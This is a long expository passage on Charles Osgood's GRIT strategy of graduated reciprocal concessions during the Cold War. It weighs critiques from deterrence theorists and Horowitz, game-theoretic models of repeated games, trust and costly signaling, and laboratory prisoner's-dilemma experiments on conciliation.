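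GRIT has a fairly good answer to the objection that concessions signal weakness. A rival infers weakness mainly when it thinks its own threats produced the concession, and a government following GRIT can begin in an area where nobody is threatening it. The answer is much weaker once a crisis has begun, because in 1962 Osgood wanted the initiatives to continue even during crises. If Moscow were restricting access to Berlin while Washington carried out a concession it had scheduled months earlier, Soviet leaders could easily believe that the pressure was working.

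A different difficulty is that the United States had also promised to defend Western Europe. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), describes the political scientist Glenn Snyder's stability-instability paradox. If each side's nuclear forces are safe from attack, neither can credibly threaten all-out war over anything less than an all-out attack on itself. The minimum force that Osgood wanted to keep might therefore deter an attack on the United States but not one on Western Europe. Kahn knew many Europeans who opposed any reliable limit on the use of force, because a war that was sure to stay limited would be more tempting to start.

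Osgood's rules address part of this worry by keeping conventional forces roughly equal wherever they face each other. Another reply comes from Jervis, who argues that no leader can be sure a limited war will stay limited. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 against Moscow's wishes, and the incident convinced Kennedy that he could not let the crisis go on. Fear of losing control can deter an attack on an ally even if the United States cannot destroy the Soviet nuclear force. The United States could then give up many surplus missiles without abandoning Europe. An ally might still not be reassured, since its safety would depend on a danger that nobody controls and that Osgood hoped to reduce.

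### Ground that is hard to recover

Osgood's main safeguard was that the power to retaliate would remain intact. But in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that people greatly underestimated how hard it was to keep that power. He wrote that a retaliatory force has to be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to strike, reach enemy territory, get past the defenses and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. A journalist had claimed that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter a country with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that even in strong shelters at ten separate sites, each bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving.

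An example from Kahn shows how this applies to a concession. American bombers had about 50 home bases. Suppose the Soviets secretly acquired 300 missiles and aimed six at each base, and each missile had an even chance of working. A base would survive only if all six missiles failed, a 1 in 64 chance, so the chance that at least one base survived would be about 55 percent. (Kahn thought the odds favored the loss of every base, but his figures put that at about 45 percent.) Now suppose the United States had closed ten bases as a friendly gesture, and the Soviets spread the same 300 missiles over the remaining 40. The chance that at least one base survived to retaliate from would fall to about 21 percent, so closing a fifth of the bases would have cut that chance by more than half.

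Osgood would rightly say that this step breaks his rule, but a government has to know beforehand which steps break it, and Wohlstetter thought that even experts made critical errors in such calculations. He added that a totalitarian country could hide its forces better than a democracy could, and that an attacker could choose its moment. Still, Kahn's example leaves out bombers already in the air and missiles at sea, and he warned that nobody could predict the results of a missile attack by arithmetic alone. The objection was strongest in the late 1950s, when American retaliation depended on bombers, and it weakened as the Polaris submarines went to sea.

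Lost time may be harder to make up than lost bases. Kahn estimated that the technology of war was completely revolutionized about every five years, so a country that paused for two years might fall well behind. He also feared the period after an agreement broke down, when the side that could rearm faster might be tempted to start a war before its rival caught up. The American debate over the hydrogen bomb had centered on a similar fear. According to Jervis, opponents of a crash program believed the United States had enough margin to survive even if the Soviets gained a lead, while advocates thought that if the Soviets built the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

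Thomas Schelling's essay in *Daedalus* partly supports Osgood here. Schelling argued that cheating brings a greater advantage when both sides have few weapons, because a small hidden force can then make a large difference. He thought Americans had stayed calm after the first Soviet satellite in 1957 because their arsenal was too large for one achievement to upset the balance. By the same reasoning, the first rounds of GRIT, which start from thousands of weapons, should be the safest, and the danger should grow as the strategy succeeds and arsenals shrink.

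### Safe steps and persuasive steps

Nearly all of these replies depend on keeping the steps small. Fromm quotes an early list of Osgood's criteria in which a concession should be clearly disadvantageous militarily, "yet not cripplingly so", and the enemy should clearly see it as reducing the threat. These requirements are in tension. If Washington dismantles 20 missiles and keeps enough to destroy every large Soviet city, a frightened planner in Moscow has little reason to feel safer.

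Suppose Washington gains 4 from a concession if the Soviets are frightened, because it calms them, and loses 6 if they are ambitious, because they exploit it. On average, the concession is worth making if the chance that they are ambitious is below 40 percent. If Washington halves the step and the gain and the loss also halve, to 2 and 3, the threshold is still 40 percent. But if the smaller step reassures so little that the gain falls to 1 while the loss is still 3, the threshold drops to 25 percent. Washington then has less to lose, but it needs more confidence in Soviet intentions before the step makes sense.

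Osgood's answer was to persist, but he and the strategists had less evidence on this point than on any other. A frightened government might change its mind as the conciliatory steps accumulated, or it might explain each one away.

### The deterrence model and the spiral model

Jervis developed the contrast between two explanations of war that underlies this dispute. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes on his work, describes both. In the spiral model, one government punishes another, believing this will improve its behavior. The other becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse, so the first punishes it harder, until two countries with only minor differences are close to war. In the deterrence model, one government makes concessions to the other, hoping for the same result. The other concludes that its threats worked and demands more. When the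 first government finally decides to stand firm, its rival does not believe the warning and goes too far.

The usual examples are 1914 for the spiral model and the late 1930s for failed deterrence, though Jervis cautions that neither history fits its model closely. He attributes much of the disagreement to different views of the adversary. Deterrence theorists often describe one side as defending the status quo and the other as challenging it, whereas in the spiral model both sides may be defending what they have. People who think Moscow is afraid will therefore expect GRIT to reassure it, while those who think it wants to expand will expect GRIT to tempt it to do so.

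Watching what Moscow does may not settle the matter, because the same behavior is consistent with either view.

| What Moscow does | If it mainly fears attack | If it mainly wants gains |
|---|---|---|
| Builds more missiles | It is preparing to defend itself | It wants the power to make threats |
| Ignores a concession | It suspects a trick | It is waiting for the next one |
| Makes a small concession in return | It is testing whether restraint is safe | It is paying a little to get more |
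| Backs down under a threat | It is alarmed, and will arm before the next crisis | It found the price too high this time |

American planners often did not try to tell frightened adversaries from ambitious ones. Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, writes that much Cold War deterrence planning rested on presumptions about Soviet motives. Analysts inferred intentions from the worst that Soviet forces could do. That method makes a frightened country with many missiles look the same as an ambitious one. It also leaves out governments that are both frightened and ambitious, with which threats and concessions are both risky.

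MIT OpenCourseWare lists conditions under which threats are safer than conciliation, and others under which conciliation is safer. Threats are safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because it is probably testing whether others have noticed. Some aggressors, such as Germany under Wilhelm II, do not see themselves that way, and conciliation may work better with them. Conceding to a demand that the rival knows is unjustified is more dangerous than conceding to a fair one. Concessions are also more dangerous if the rival can use them to take more. A radar station that sends Moscow warnings adds nothing to Soviet offensive power, but a strip of territory might. Osgood's rules limit the size of a concession, but the kind of concession may matter as much.

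The two processes can also occur together. Separate notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a government that bullies another because it thinks the other side's people are cowards. Earlier appeasement may have given it that idea, and the victim's firm response can then start a spiral.

### Criticism from a supporter of disarmament

Horowitz, whose 1965 essay distinguished unilateral initiatives from unilateral disarmament, wanted disarmament and called the unilateralist position noble. But he thought its supporters had misjudged the conflict. They assumed that the American and Soviet economies were becoming more alike and that this would ease the conflict. Horowitz replied that two countries can produce similar goods and still compete for influence, and that decades of ideological rivalry had become useful to both political systems. He saw the Cold War as "a matter of national interests, and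 not of wills". If he was right, a friendlier Soviet image of America would help but would not resolve the dispute over who governed Berlin.

He also doubted that officials under stress would respond rationally to a rational policy, especially when they gained so little by doing so. Osgood started from much the same psychology but drew the opposite conclusion, that a government should reduce the stress first. But Osgood has to show that officials who are too frightened to judge a threat can still judge a concession well enough to respond to it.

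The political scientist Mulford Sibley had expected labor to support disarmament once leaders adopted the policy and fear subsided. Horowitz thought this unrealistic because workers in military industries depended on the Cold War for their livelihoods and had been among the most belligerent groups in the country. Initiatives might frighten them more than the arms race did. Osgood's opening steps, such as exchanging warnings or easing travel, would not close any factories, but later steps would, and none of his ten rules deals with the people who would lose their jobs.

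Horowitz's last complaint was philosophical. Deterrence theorists assumed that people were purely selfish and unilateralists assumed that altruism was just as strong, but he thought that real conduct lay somewhere in between. This criticism fits Fromm better than Osgood, whose strategy requires only that the Soviets value their own safety.

Horowitz reversed Osgood's order. He wanted the two powers to begin with limited agreements, including curbs on the spread of nuclear weapons, fixed annual cuts in military spending and a nonaggression treaty between their alliances. He expected these to make unilateral steps easier. The failure of the Geneva talks in 1960 counts against him. By 1965, however, the superpowers had a direct communications link and a test ban treaty. Horowitz credited unilateral pressure with some part in both, so his own examples do not show whether agreements or unilateral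 steps have to come first.

### Schelling's reciprocal measures

Deterrence theorists did not advocate threats alone. Kahn wrote that arms control, including unilateral measures, was necessary if the world was to reach 1975 without a major catastrophe, and that some unilateral concessions could help prevent accidental war. Fromm, arguing for disarmament, quoted Kahn's statement that, apart from ideology and security, the superpowers had no objective quarrel worth the risks they were running.

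Schelling belonged to both groups. Jervis observes that his writing on deterrence stressed the danger of looking weak, while his writing on arms control stressed the need to assure an adversary that it would not be attacked if it held back. His *Daedalus* essay proposes something close to GRIT. He suggested that a government could perhaps make a proposal simply by acting on it, then continue if the other side did something comparable. He thought the superpowers already did this. Their bombers kept to certain patrol lines, and neither jammed the other's military communications. They had also stopped nuclear tests in 1958 without a treaty, each expecting the other to resume if it did. That moratorium collapsed in 1961, but at the time of the essay it was his best example of arms control by tacit bargaining, in which the parties reach an understanding through conduct and hints.

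He also suggested that the two sides exchange information. Suppose each side feels safe as long as its rival has no more than twice as many missiles. If both have 100 and know it, neither needs to build. If Washington wrongly believes that Moscow has 500, it builds up to 250, and Moscow then needs 125 to feel safe. Moscow could have prevented both increases by disclosing its true number. Disclosure would have been in its own interest, but it would also have given up a useful bluff and perhaps revealed where the missiles were.

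Schelling disagreed with Osgood about the need for trust and the form restraint should take. He thought common interests could support restraint without trust, and that the two sides might understand each other better if they openly admitted their distrust. Ancient despots who distrusted each other had exchanged hostages and drunk from the same glass, and perhaps some affection grew between their families later. He also believed that unwritten limits last only if they are simple, preferably all or nothing. A halt to every test is easy to recognize, but partial limits that each side chooses for itself are unlikely to match. Osgood's rule that concessions should vary in kind and place makes a match even less likely.

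In practice, Schelling and Osgood differ most on what a government should do if the other side does not respond. Schelling would continue a unilateral measure only as long as the other side matched it, whereas Osgood would carry on for a considerable period without an answer. Schelling did not know whether the Soviets would respond to either approach. He also doubted that the armed services, the diplomats and a divided Congress could hold to one philosophy long enough to convey it to a suspicious enemy, but he wrote that "it is worth trying".

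## How game theorists account for conciliation

Osgood's reasons for patience with a silent rival were psychological. Game theorists have since worked out when conciliation serves a government's own interest, using only its payoffs and its beliefs about the rival. Much of GRIT can be justified this way, without Osgood's psychology. The main exception is the assumption that a rival will draw the right conclusion from what it sees.

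### Restraint in a repeated game

Suppose Washington and Moscow play the prisoner's dilemma every year with no fixed end, and each follows the harsh rule of holding back until the other arms, then arming forever. The standard notation for the payoffs is *T* (temptation) for arming alone, *R* (reward) for mutual restraint, *P* (punishment) for mutual arming, and *S* (the "sucker's payoff") for holding back alone. In the earlier payoff table, these are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

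The outcome also depends on δ (delta), the weight that a government gives to the next round compared with this one. δ is lower if the government is impatient or thinks the contest may soon end. A government that values the next round's payoff at 95 percent of this round's, and sees an 80 percent chance that the rivalry will continue, has a δ of 0.76.

If both sides hold back forever, each gets *R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − δ). A side that arms gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, or *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

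*R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the payoffs above, the minimum δ is 2/4, or 0.5. A government that gives next year at least half the weight of this year does at least as well by holding back, even though arming has the higher payoff in any single year. At a δ of 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and arming 14. At 0.3, restraint is worth about 4.3 and arming about 5.4, so cooperation breaks down.

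In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod suggests raising δ by making the rounds more frequent. If a government values a payoff two years away at half its present worth, its δ is 0.5 for rounds two years apart, about 0.71 for rounds a year apart and about 0.84 for rounds six months apart. Axelrod therefore recommends dividing an arms treaty into many small stages, so that cheating at any one stage gains little compared with the cooperation it would destroy. Henry Kissinger did this after the 1973 war, arranging for Israel to withdraw from the Sinai in stages that matched Egyptian steps toward normal relations. Osgood's small steps have the same advantage.

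Conciliation doesn't require the two sides to like each other. During the First World War, units that faced each other across the same trenches for long periods often avoided shooting to kill, as long as the enemy did the same. A British officer who took over a sector from the French learned that they fired two shots for every one that came over, but never fired first. Such arrangements lasted, despite the generals' attempts to end them, because each unit knew it would meet the same enemy the next day.

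Repetition leaves much of GRIT unexplained, because permanent arming by both sides also remains an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ. Axelrod shows that cooperative players can establish themselves in a hostile population if they arrive in a small cluster. At a δ of 0.9, only about 5 percent of their interactions need to be with each other. The two superpowers had no such cluster, because each faced only the other. The repeated game is therefore better at explaining how mutual restraint can last than how two armed governments can begin it.

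### Tit for tat and the way out of a feud

Permanent punishment would also be a dangerous rule for real governments, since one false report of a missile test would end restraint for good. Tit for tat punishes each defection only once. It became famous through two tournaments in which Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The first had 14 entries and games of 200 moves. Tit for tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won with an average of 504 points, while unbroken cooperation would have earned 600. Of the eight programs that never defected first, the one that retaliated permanently scored lowest. Tit for tat also won the second tournament, which had 62 entries, although the entrants knew the result of the first.

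Tit for tat needs a higher discount factor δ than permanent punishment does, because its punishment is milder. A rival can alternate between arming and holding back, collecting 5, then 0, then 5, and so on. This is worth 5/(1 − δ²), against 3/(1 − δ) for steady restraint, so alternating is better unless δ is at least 2/3. When δ is between 1/2 and 2/3, the threat of permanent punishment can sustain cooperation but tit for tat cannot.

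Two players who both follow tit for tat can also trap each other. If Moscow arms once by mistake, Washington arms in the next round while Moscow, copying Washington's earlier restraint, holds back. They then keep alternating, and a second mistake can leave both arming every round. In one tournament game, tit for tat met JOSS, a program that played the same way but occasionally defected unprovoked. JOSS did so on the sixth move and again on the twenty-fifth. From then on both programs defected until the end, finishing with 236 and 241 points.

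Unprompted concessions can end mutual arming, but a single one is not enough. Suppose both sides have been arming, Moscow follows tit for tat, and Washington decides to hold back. Moscow still arms in that round because it copies Washington's previous move. Moscow will hold back in the next round, so both sides hold back together only if Washington concedes again before it has seen any response.

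| Round | Washington concedes once, then plays tit for tat | Washington concedes twice, then plays tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Washington holds back, Moscow arms | Washington holds back, Moscow arms |
| 2 | Washington arms, Moscow holds back | Both hold back |
| 3 | Washington holds back, Moscow arms | Both hold back |
| 4 | Washington arms, Moscow holds back | Both hold back |

Osgood's advice to keep making concessions without waiting for an answer follows here from the timing of the moves alone. If a government returns to strict reciprocity after one unanswered concession, a steady arms race becomes one in which the two sides take turns arming and conceding.

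Whether the attempt is worthwhile depends on how likely Moscow is to reciprocate. At a δ of 0.9, continued mutual arming is worth 10 to Washington. Two concessions are worth 27 if Moscow is playing tit for tat, and 8.1 if Moscow will arm whatever happens. Washington risks 1.9 to gain 17, so it should try if it puts the chance that Moscow will reciprocate above about 10 percent. This threshold is low because being exploited is only slightly worse than an arms race in the table. If holding back alone were worth −10 instead of 0, the threshold would be about 75 percent. Deterrence theorists had something like the second figure in mind, and Osgood's rule of keeping a secure retaliatory force was meant to keep governments closer to the first.

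Axelrod thought tit for tat might be too strict, and suggested returning "only nine-tenths of a tit for a tat". At a δ of 0.9, this would still deter a rival from defecting. A single defection gains the rival 2 points immediately, but it can expect to lose 0.9 × 0.9 × 3, or about 2.4, from punishment in the next round. A program that retaliated only after two defections in a row would have won the first tournament. But a rival that knew this rule could defect in every other round without punishment, averaging 4 points while its victim averaged 1.5. GRIT carries a similar danger, since Osgood tolerated several unanswered steps, though he kept them small.

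Mistakes matter less in a varied field of players than between two rivals who meet only each other. When Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1 percent chance that a player would misread the last move, tit for tat won again. But two tit for tat players who occasionally misread each other would drift between mutual restraint, taking turns arming, and mutual arming. Over a very long contest, they would average 2.25 points a round instead of the 3 they would earn from steady mutual restraint.

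The effect of a mistake also depends on who knows about it. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) describes models in which public misperceptions eventually lead to cooperation, while private ones lead to conflict traps. If both governments know that a radar operator mistook a flock of birds for bombers, the other side can make allowances for the response, but if only the operator's government knows what the operator saw, its response looks like unprovoked aggression. This is a further reason to follow Osgood's advice to announce each step publicly and choose steps that are easy to check.

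### A rival whose aims are unknown

In the examples so far, each side knows the other's payoffs, but the dispute between Osgood and his critics was largely about what those payoffs were. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) builds uncertainty about payoffs into the game. Each government is either trustworthy, meaning it would rather return cooperation than exploit it, or untrustworthy, meaning it would rather exploit it. Each knows its own type but can only estimate the other's. Trust, in this model, is the probability that the other side is trustworthy.

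A trustworthy but cautious government might get 4 from mutual cooperation, 3 from exploiting the other side, 1 from mutual defection and 0 from being exploited. Suppose it thinks its rival is trustworthy with probability *p*, and expects a trustworthy rival to cooperate and an untrustworthy one to defect. Cooperation is then worth 4*p* and defection is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so the government should cooperate only if *p* is at least 0.5.

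This threshold depends heavily on how much exploitation would hurt. If being exploited were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the government would need a *p* of only one third. Jervis illustrates this with Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with a stable government, so it could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear. Austria had strong neighbors and feared that foreign revolutions would spread, so it would already be in grave danger by the time an aggressor's intentions were clear. Two governments with equally peaceful aims may therefore need very different amounts of trust before they cooperate.

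Now suppose the cautious government is in Moscow and puts the chance that Washington is trustworthy at 0.3. This is below 0.5, so it arms. Washington then makes a conciliatory gesture. Every trustworthy government in Washington's position would make it, and a share *q* of untrustworthy ones would imitate it. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, Moscow's trust becomes

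0.3/(0.3 + 0.7*q*).

An example with 100 possible American governments, 30 of them trustworthy, makes this easier to see. All 30 make the gesture. Moscow's trust rises to 1 if none of the other 70 would imitate it, and stays at 0.3 if all of them would, because Moscow then learns nothing from the gesture. Trust reaches 0.5 only if no more than 30 of the 70 would imitate it, so *q*, the share of untrustworthy governments that imitate, can be at most 3/7. When a fifth of them imitate, trust rises to about 0.68, and Moscow's best choice changes from arming to restraint.

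In this calculation, Moscow learns something about the government it faces from the gesture, but its preferences do not change and it need not feel friendlier. Osgood wanted to change a rival's expectations, and the model describes how an unsentimental rival might revise them itself. If Moscow had started with a trust of only 0.1, however, the gesture would have succeeded only if no more than one in nine untrustworthy governments would have made the same gesture.

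### Cheap gestures and costly ones

A conciliatory gesture is a costly signal if it reveals a government's intentions because a government with other intentions would lose too much by imitating it. Kydd's central result is that trustworthy governments can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones are.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes his two-round version of the game. Both sides choose whether to cooperate, observe each other's choice, revise their beliefs and choose again. The first-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by a weight, α, so a small α means a small opening step.

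In one example, an untrustworthy government gets 4 points from exploiting the other side, 3 from mutual cooperation, 1 from mutual defection and 0 from being exploited. If it cooperates in the first round to appear trustworthy, it loses 1 point whatever the other side does, or α points once the round is weighted by α. It gains in the second round only if the other side is trustworthy and now believes the bluff, in which case it gets 4 points instead of 1. If it sees a 0.3 probability that the other side is trustworthy, its expected gain is 0.3 × 3, or 0.9, so it will bluff if α is below 0.9.

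If a trustworthy government cooperates in the first round, it gains α if the other side cooperates and loses α if the other side defects. Since the other side has a 0.3 chance of cooperating, the government loses 0.4α on average. But it also gets a 0.3 chance of mutual cooperation in the second round, which is again worth 0.9 more on average than mutual defection. It will therefore take the risk as long as α is no more than 2.25. When α is between 0.9 and 2.25, trustworthy governments cooperate in the first round and untrustworthy ones do not, so the first round reveals whether a government is trustworthy.

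The same calculation at lower levels of trust gives smaller opening steps.

| Initial trust | Smallest α that deters a bluff | Largest α a trustworthy government will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 2.25 |

A smaller step is convincing when there is less trust, because a bluff succeeds only against a trustworthy opponent. If few opponents are trustworthy, a bluffer can expect little reward, so a modest sacrifice is enough to discourage bluffing.

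According to Yoder and Haynes, Kydd shows that some suitable range exists however little the two sides trust each other at the start. Offensive realists, who think governments must assume the worst about each other, had argued that suitable conditions rarely arise. In their view, a gesture is either so safe that anyone would make it or so dangerous that nobody would, which they call a "Goldilocks problem". Kydd's result answers them in principle, but a suitable step can be hard to choose in practice. When trust is 0.1, suitable steps range only from 0.30 to 0.375. If Washington mistakenly thought that trust was 0.2, it might propose a step of 0.6, which a trustworthy Moscow would be too frightened to match.

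Osgood's advice to begin with nearly safe steps now looks questionable. At a trust level of 0.3, the opening step would have to be almost as important as everything that followed. If Washington took a much smaller step, Moscow would be right to infer little from it, because many untrustworthy governments would do the same.

Part of this conflict disappears if a gesture requires one type to give up much more than the other. The radar station in the earlier example would deprive a government planning a bomber attack of surprise, but an honest government would lose almost nothing. Both types give up about the same by selling grain or letting scientists travel, so a suspicious rival learns very little from these gestures. Yoder and Haynes give other examples of acts that require an expansionist state to give up more, such as passing up an easy chance to expand or buying mainly defensive weapons.

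Osgood's rules do not clearly distinguish gestures of this kind from merely pleasant ones. A game theorist would ask how much a government that meant to attack would lose by taking each step. Even the radar station is an imperfect test, because a government that planned to attack with submarines or missiles could run it without losing much.

### Starting small

A graduated series of low-risk gestures can also build enough trust for cooperation when no single one would. If the first gesture carries so little risk that 80 percent of untrustworthy governments would also make it, it raises Moscow's trust only from 0.3 to about 0.35. But if another fifth of the remaining untrustworthy governments drop out at each later step, trust reaches 0.40 after the second gesture, 0.46 after the third and 0.51 after the fourth, at which point Moscow has reason to cooperate.

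The result depends on more governments dropping out at each step. If the same 80 percent imitate every gesture because they are waiting for something larger, trust stays at 0.35 however long the series continues. Repeating an easily copied step therefore achieves little, and the steps have to become harder to copy. This supports the graduated part of Osgood's strategy but raises a question about his rule for a silent rival, which keeps unanswered steps at about the same size. Such a series may eventually provide no further evidence of Washington's intentions.

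Economists have studied the same problem in business partnerships. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson models two partners who jointly decide how much is at stake and then choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. In the best equilibria, they generally start with low stakes and raise them over time. Good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are at first. A project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, applies the idea to arms reductions and troop withdrawals. Countries usually make these in phases because a country that honored a huge agreement would face disaster if the other cheated. Starting small can also induce a party with no interest in long-term cooperation to cheat early, while little is at stake.

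Untrustworthy governments will reveal themselves at once only if the stakes do not rise too fast. A rival that expects a much larger concession next year will behave well this year to receive it. In the two-round example, at a trust of 0.3, the second round can be at most about 11 percent larger than the first. At a trust of 0.1, it can be more than three times as large, because the other side is less likely to be trustworthy and therefore exploitable. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016), in *Starting Small*, reach a related conclusion about a prisoner's dilemma played twice. They assume that some people will cooperate as long as their partner is likely enough to do the same. With such people present, making the second stage larger than the first, "but not too much larger", can increase cooperation.

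Steps that grow slowly enough give a dishonest government a reason to cheat early, which partly answers Wheeler's objection that GRIT cannot tell an honest government from one waiting for a concession worth exploiting. But the process may also be quicker than the one Osgood described, because the good and bad partners separate quickly in Watson's best equilibria. He notes that the result differs when the arrangement must also pass a strong test of whether the partners would renegotiate it. Two governments that cannot hold each other to a schedule may therefore need longer than his best case allows.

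### The problem of a last round

Repetition and gradual steps do much less to encourage cooperation if both sides know when the contest will end. Suppose Washington and Moscow will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times. In the tenth round, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so both arm. In the ninth, each knows that the other will arm next time whatever it does now, so holding back earns no reward and both arm again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so cooperation never begins.

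Real players do not always reason this far. In Axelrod's first tournament, everyone knew that each game would last 200 moves, yet the programs that avoided defecting first cooperated with each other until nearly the end. For the second tournament, he removed the known endpoint by giving each move about a 0.35 percent chance of being the last. A contest is indefinite in this sense if nobody knows when it will end, even if it is certain to end eventually.

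A rival's visible decline can also lead a player to expect the game to end soon. Axelrod quotes Caesar's explanation that Pompey's allies deserted him because they thought his prospects were hopeless and so had nothing to gain from staying loyal. Similarly, customers of a failing manufacturer begin finding reasons not to pay for its goods. In an arms race, the last round might be a breakthrough that gives one side a lead large enough to impose its will for good, as some people expect of advanced AI. A government that believed such a breakthrough was close would have little reason to protect its reputation for restraint.

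The unraveling argument depends on the governments' preferences. Two trustworthy governments that know each other's type can cooperate even in the last round, because each prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other. An untrustworthy government prefers to exploit, and if the concessions grow over time, the last one may also be the most valuable. GRIT makes this worse in one respect, because a government that will never reduce its retaliatory force lets its rival see roughly where military concessions must stop. If it can spare only 100 missiles, the rival can foresee the end of the missile reductions. Osgood's 1962 rule that the rival should not be able to predict the field, place or timing of the next step helps, because it makes the last concession harder to identify. New forms of cooperation would also help, since a rival that cheated on missiles would lose that cooperation too.

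### What remains for psychology

Bayes' rule gives Moscow a sensible level of trust only if Moscow has a sensible estimate of how many untrustworthy governments would make the same gesture. Osgood's "psycho-logic" would distort that estimate. Suppose one in five untrustworthy governments would actually make Washington's concession, so that Moscow's trust should rise from 0.3 to 0.68. An official who is convinced that the Americans would do anything to deceive him might put the share at nine in ten, and his trust would then rise only to 0.32. If he believes that every untrustworthy government would make the same gesture, no number of gestures will raise his trust, even if he applies Bayes' rule correctly.

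Jervis also points out that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which can differ from how vulnerable they are. An official who exaggerates what his country would lose by being exploited needs more trust before he will cooperate, so he may ignore a concession even when he has interpreted it correctly.

Pessimism can hurt a player even without emotion. DOWNING, a program in Axelrod's first tournament, estimated from experience whether its opponents responded to its moves, and cooperated only with opponents that did. It initially assumed that they would not respond, so it defected on its first two moves. Many opponents punished these defections, and their behavior seemed to confirm the assumption. DOWNING finished tenth, but it would have won by a large margin if it had started with the opposite assumption.

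Yoder and Haynes tested whether people revise their beliefs as Kydd's model predicts. They randomly paired 321 participants, mostly undergraduates, in thousands of two-round games played for money. Each player knew their own type and the probability that their partner was trustworthy (one third, one half or two thirds). After the first round, players guessed their partner's type and stated how confident they were.

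The players responded to incentives in the direction the model predicts. Costlier acts of cooperation came more often from trustworthy players and raised their partners' trust by more. Two trustworthy players were most likely to end up cooperating when the opening stakes were intermediate, but they did so much less often than the model predicts. Even when the chance of a trustworthy partner was two in three, both cooperated in the second round at most 54 percent of the time, in conditions where the model predicts 100 percent. When the chance was one in three, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

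Some of this may have been ordinary dislike of risk. However, trustworthy players who had defected when cooperation would have paid better were also worse at reading their partners. After seeing a partner cooperate, they raised their trust by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.25 for those who had cooperated. They guessed the partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the cooperators. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a disposition some people have and others lack. That fits Osgood's suspicion that hostile beliefs resist evidence, though these players had no history of hostility and no image of an enemy to defend. They were also students playing for about a dollar a round, and foreign ministries might judge their partners better or much worse.

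## Laboratory tests of the strategy

Unlike Yoder and Haynes, earlier psychologists began their games with a period of conflict between volunteers and an opponent. In these experiments, run from the 1960s to the 1980s, they then made the opponent conciliatory and counted how often the volunteers cooperated in response. The experiments are relevant to the dispute over whether a rival will return a concession or just take it.

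### A promise without conditions

The usual game was a prisoner's dilemma of about 30 rounds. Participants thought they were playing another person, but their opponent's choices followed a script. The experimenters could therefore give everyone the same history and vary one thing, such as the wording of a message. If cooperation then differed between groups, the thing they varied was probably the reason. However, a scripted opponent never loses patience or misreads a reply, and those are two of the most likely ways for GRIT to fail.

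In *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, Lindskold and Finch (1981) used this design to test Osgood's advice that an announcement should invite an answer without demanding one. Forty-eight people, half of them women, played 30 rounds. In the first ten, the opponent cooperated half the time. After the tenth, one group received a handwritten note that promised, in effect, "If you cooperate, I will." A second group's note promised cooperation outright and added that this was how both players could get the most points. A third group received no note. In the last ten rounds, the opponent cooperated every time.

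Both notes produced more cooperation than silence, and the unconditional note produced more than the conditional one. The difference was largest in the last ten rounds, when the opponent was easiest to exploit. Under the payoffs in the earlier table, a player who defected throughout those rounds would have earned 50 points, compared with 30 for cooperating. Participants did not know that the opponent would never retaliate, so some may have cooperated to avoid retaliation. But they would have had more reason to fear retaliation from the opponent who had set a condition, and that opponent got less cooperation.

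This is good evidence for Osgood's rule, but the unconditional note also explained why cooperation made sense for both players, and that explanation may have helped as much as the absence of a condition. If Lindskold and Finch divided the participants evenly, each group had only 16 people, too few to measure the size of the effect very precisely.

### Conciliation after hostility

In *Transforming Competitive or Cooperative Climates*, Lindskold, Betz and Walters (1986) created worse relations than those with an erratic opponent who cooperates half the time, then tried to repair them. Across two studies, 200 people played repeated rounds against a simulated opponent who could send messages. In the first study, participants faced one of four opponents: one who never cooperated, one who ignored their moves for a long time, one who was quicker to match competition than cooperation, or one who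 used threats to extract cooperation and then exploited it. Each opponent then began a series of carefully explained conciliatory moves, and cooperation rose significantly in all four conditions.

In the second study, the opponent provoked participants with threats, insults or challenges before becoming conciliatory. The participants responded cooperatively in every case. When the opponent went back to competing, this time without saying anything, the participants became highly competitive again.

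These results support Osgood's strategy more than his psychology. "Psycho-logic" predicts that people who have just been threatened or insulted will dismiss a friendly message as a trick, yet these participants came round quickly. Perhaps good explanations overcome suspicion, but more probably one session of provocation does not create the kind of enemy image Osgood had in mind. The participants also turned hostile again quickly, which suggests that neither their hostility nor their goodwill was strong. This relapse points to a practical problem as well, since a new president who dropped the policy might lose everything the previous one had gained.

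An earlier line of research gave less encouraging results. Morton Deutsch, a psychologist at Columbia University's Teachers College, had compared several scripted strategies, including one he called Turn the Other Cheek. In some conditions the opponent was a "Reformed Sinner", who adopted the strategy only after behaving badly. *Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries* (Deutsch, 1967) reports a repeat of the experiment, which he ran because he was dissatisfied with the first. Men and women had been unevenly spread across the conditions, and he had discarded many participants because they were too cooperative to encounter their assigned strategy. The results had also matched his expectations so closely that he worried he had influenced them, so he automated the second version and nearly eliminated contact with participants.

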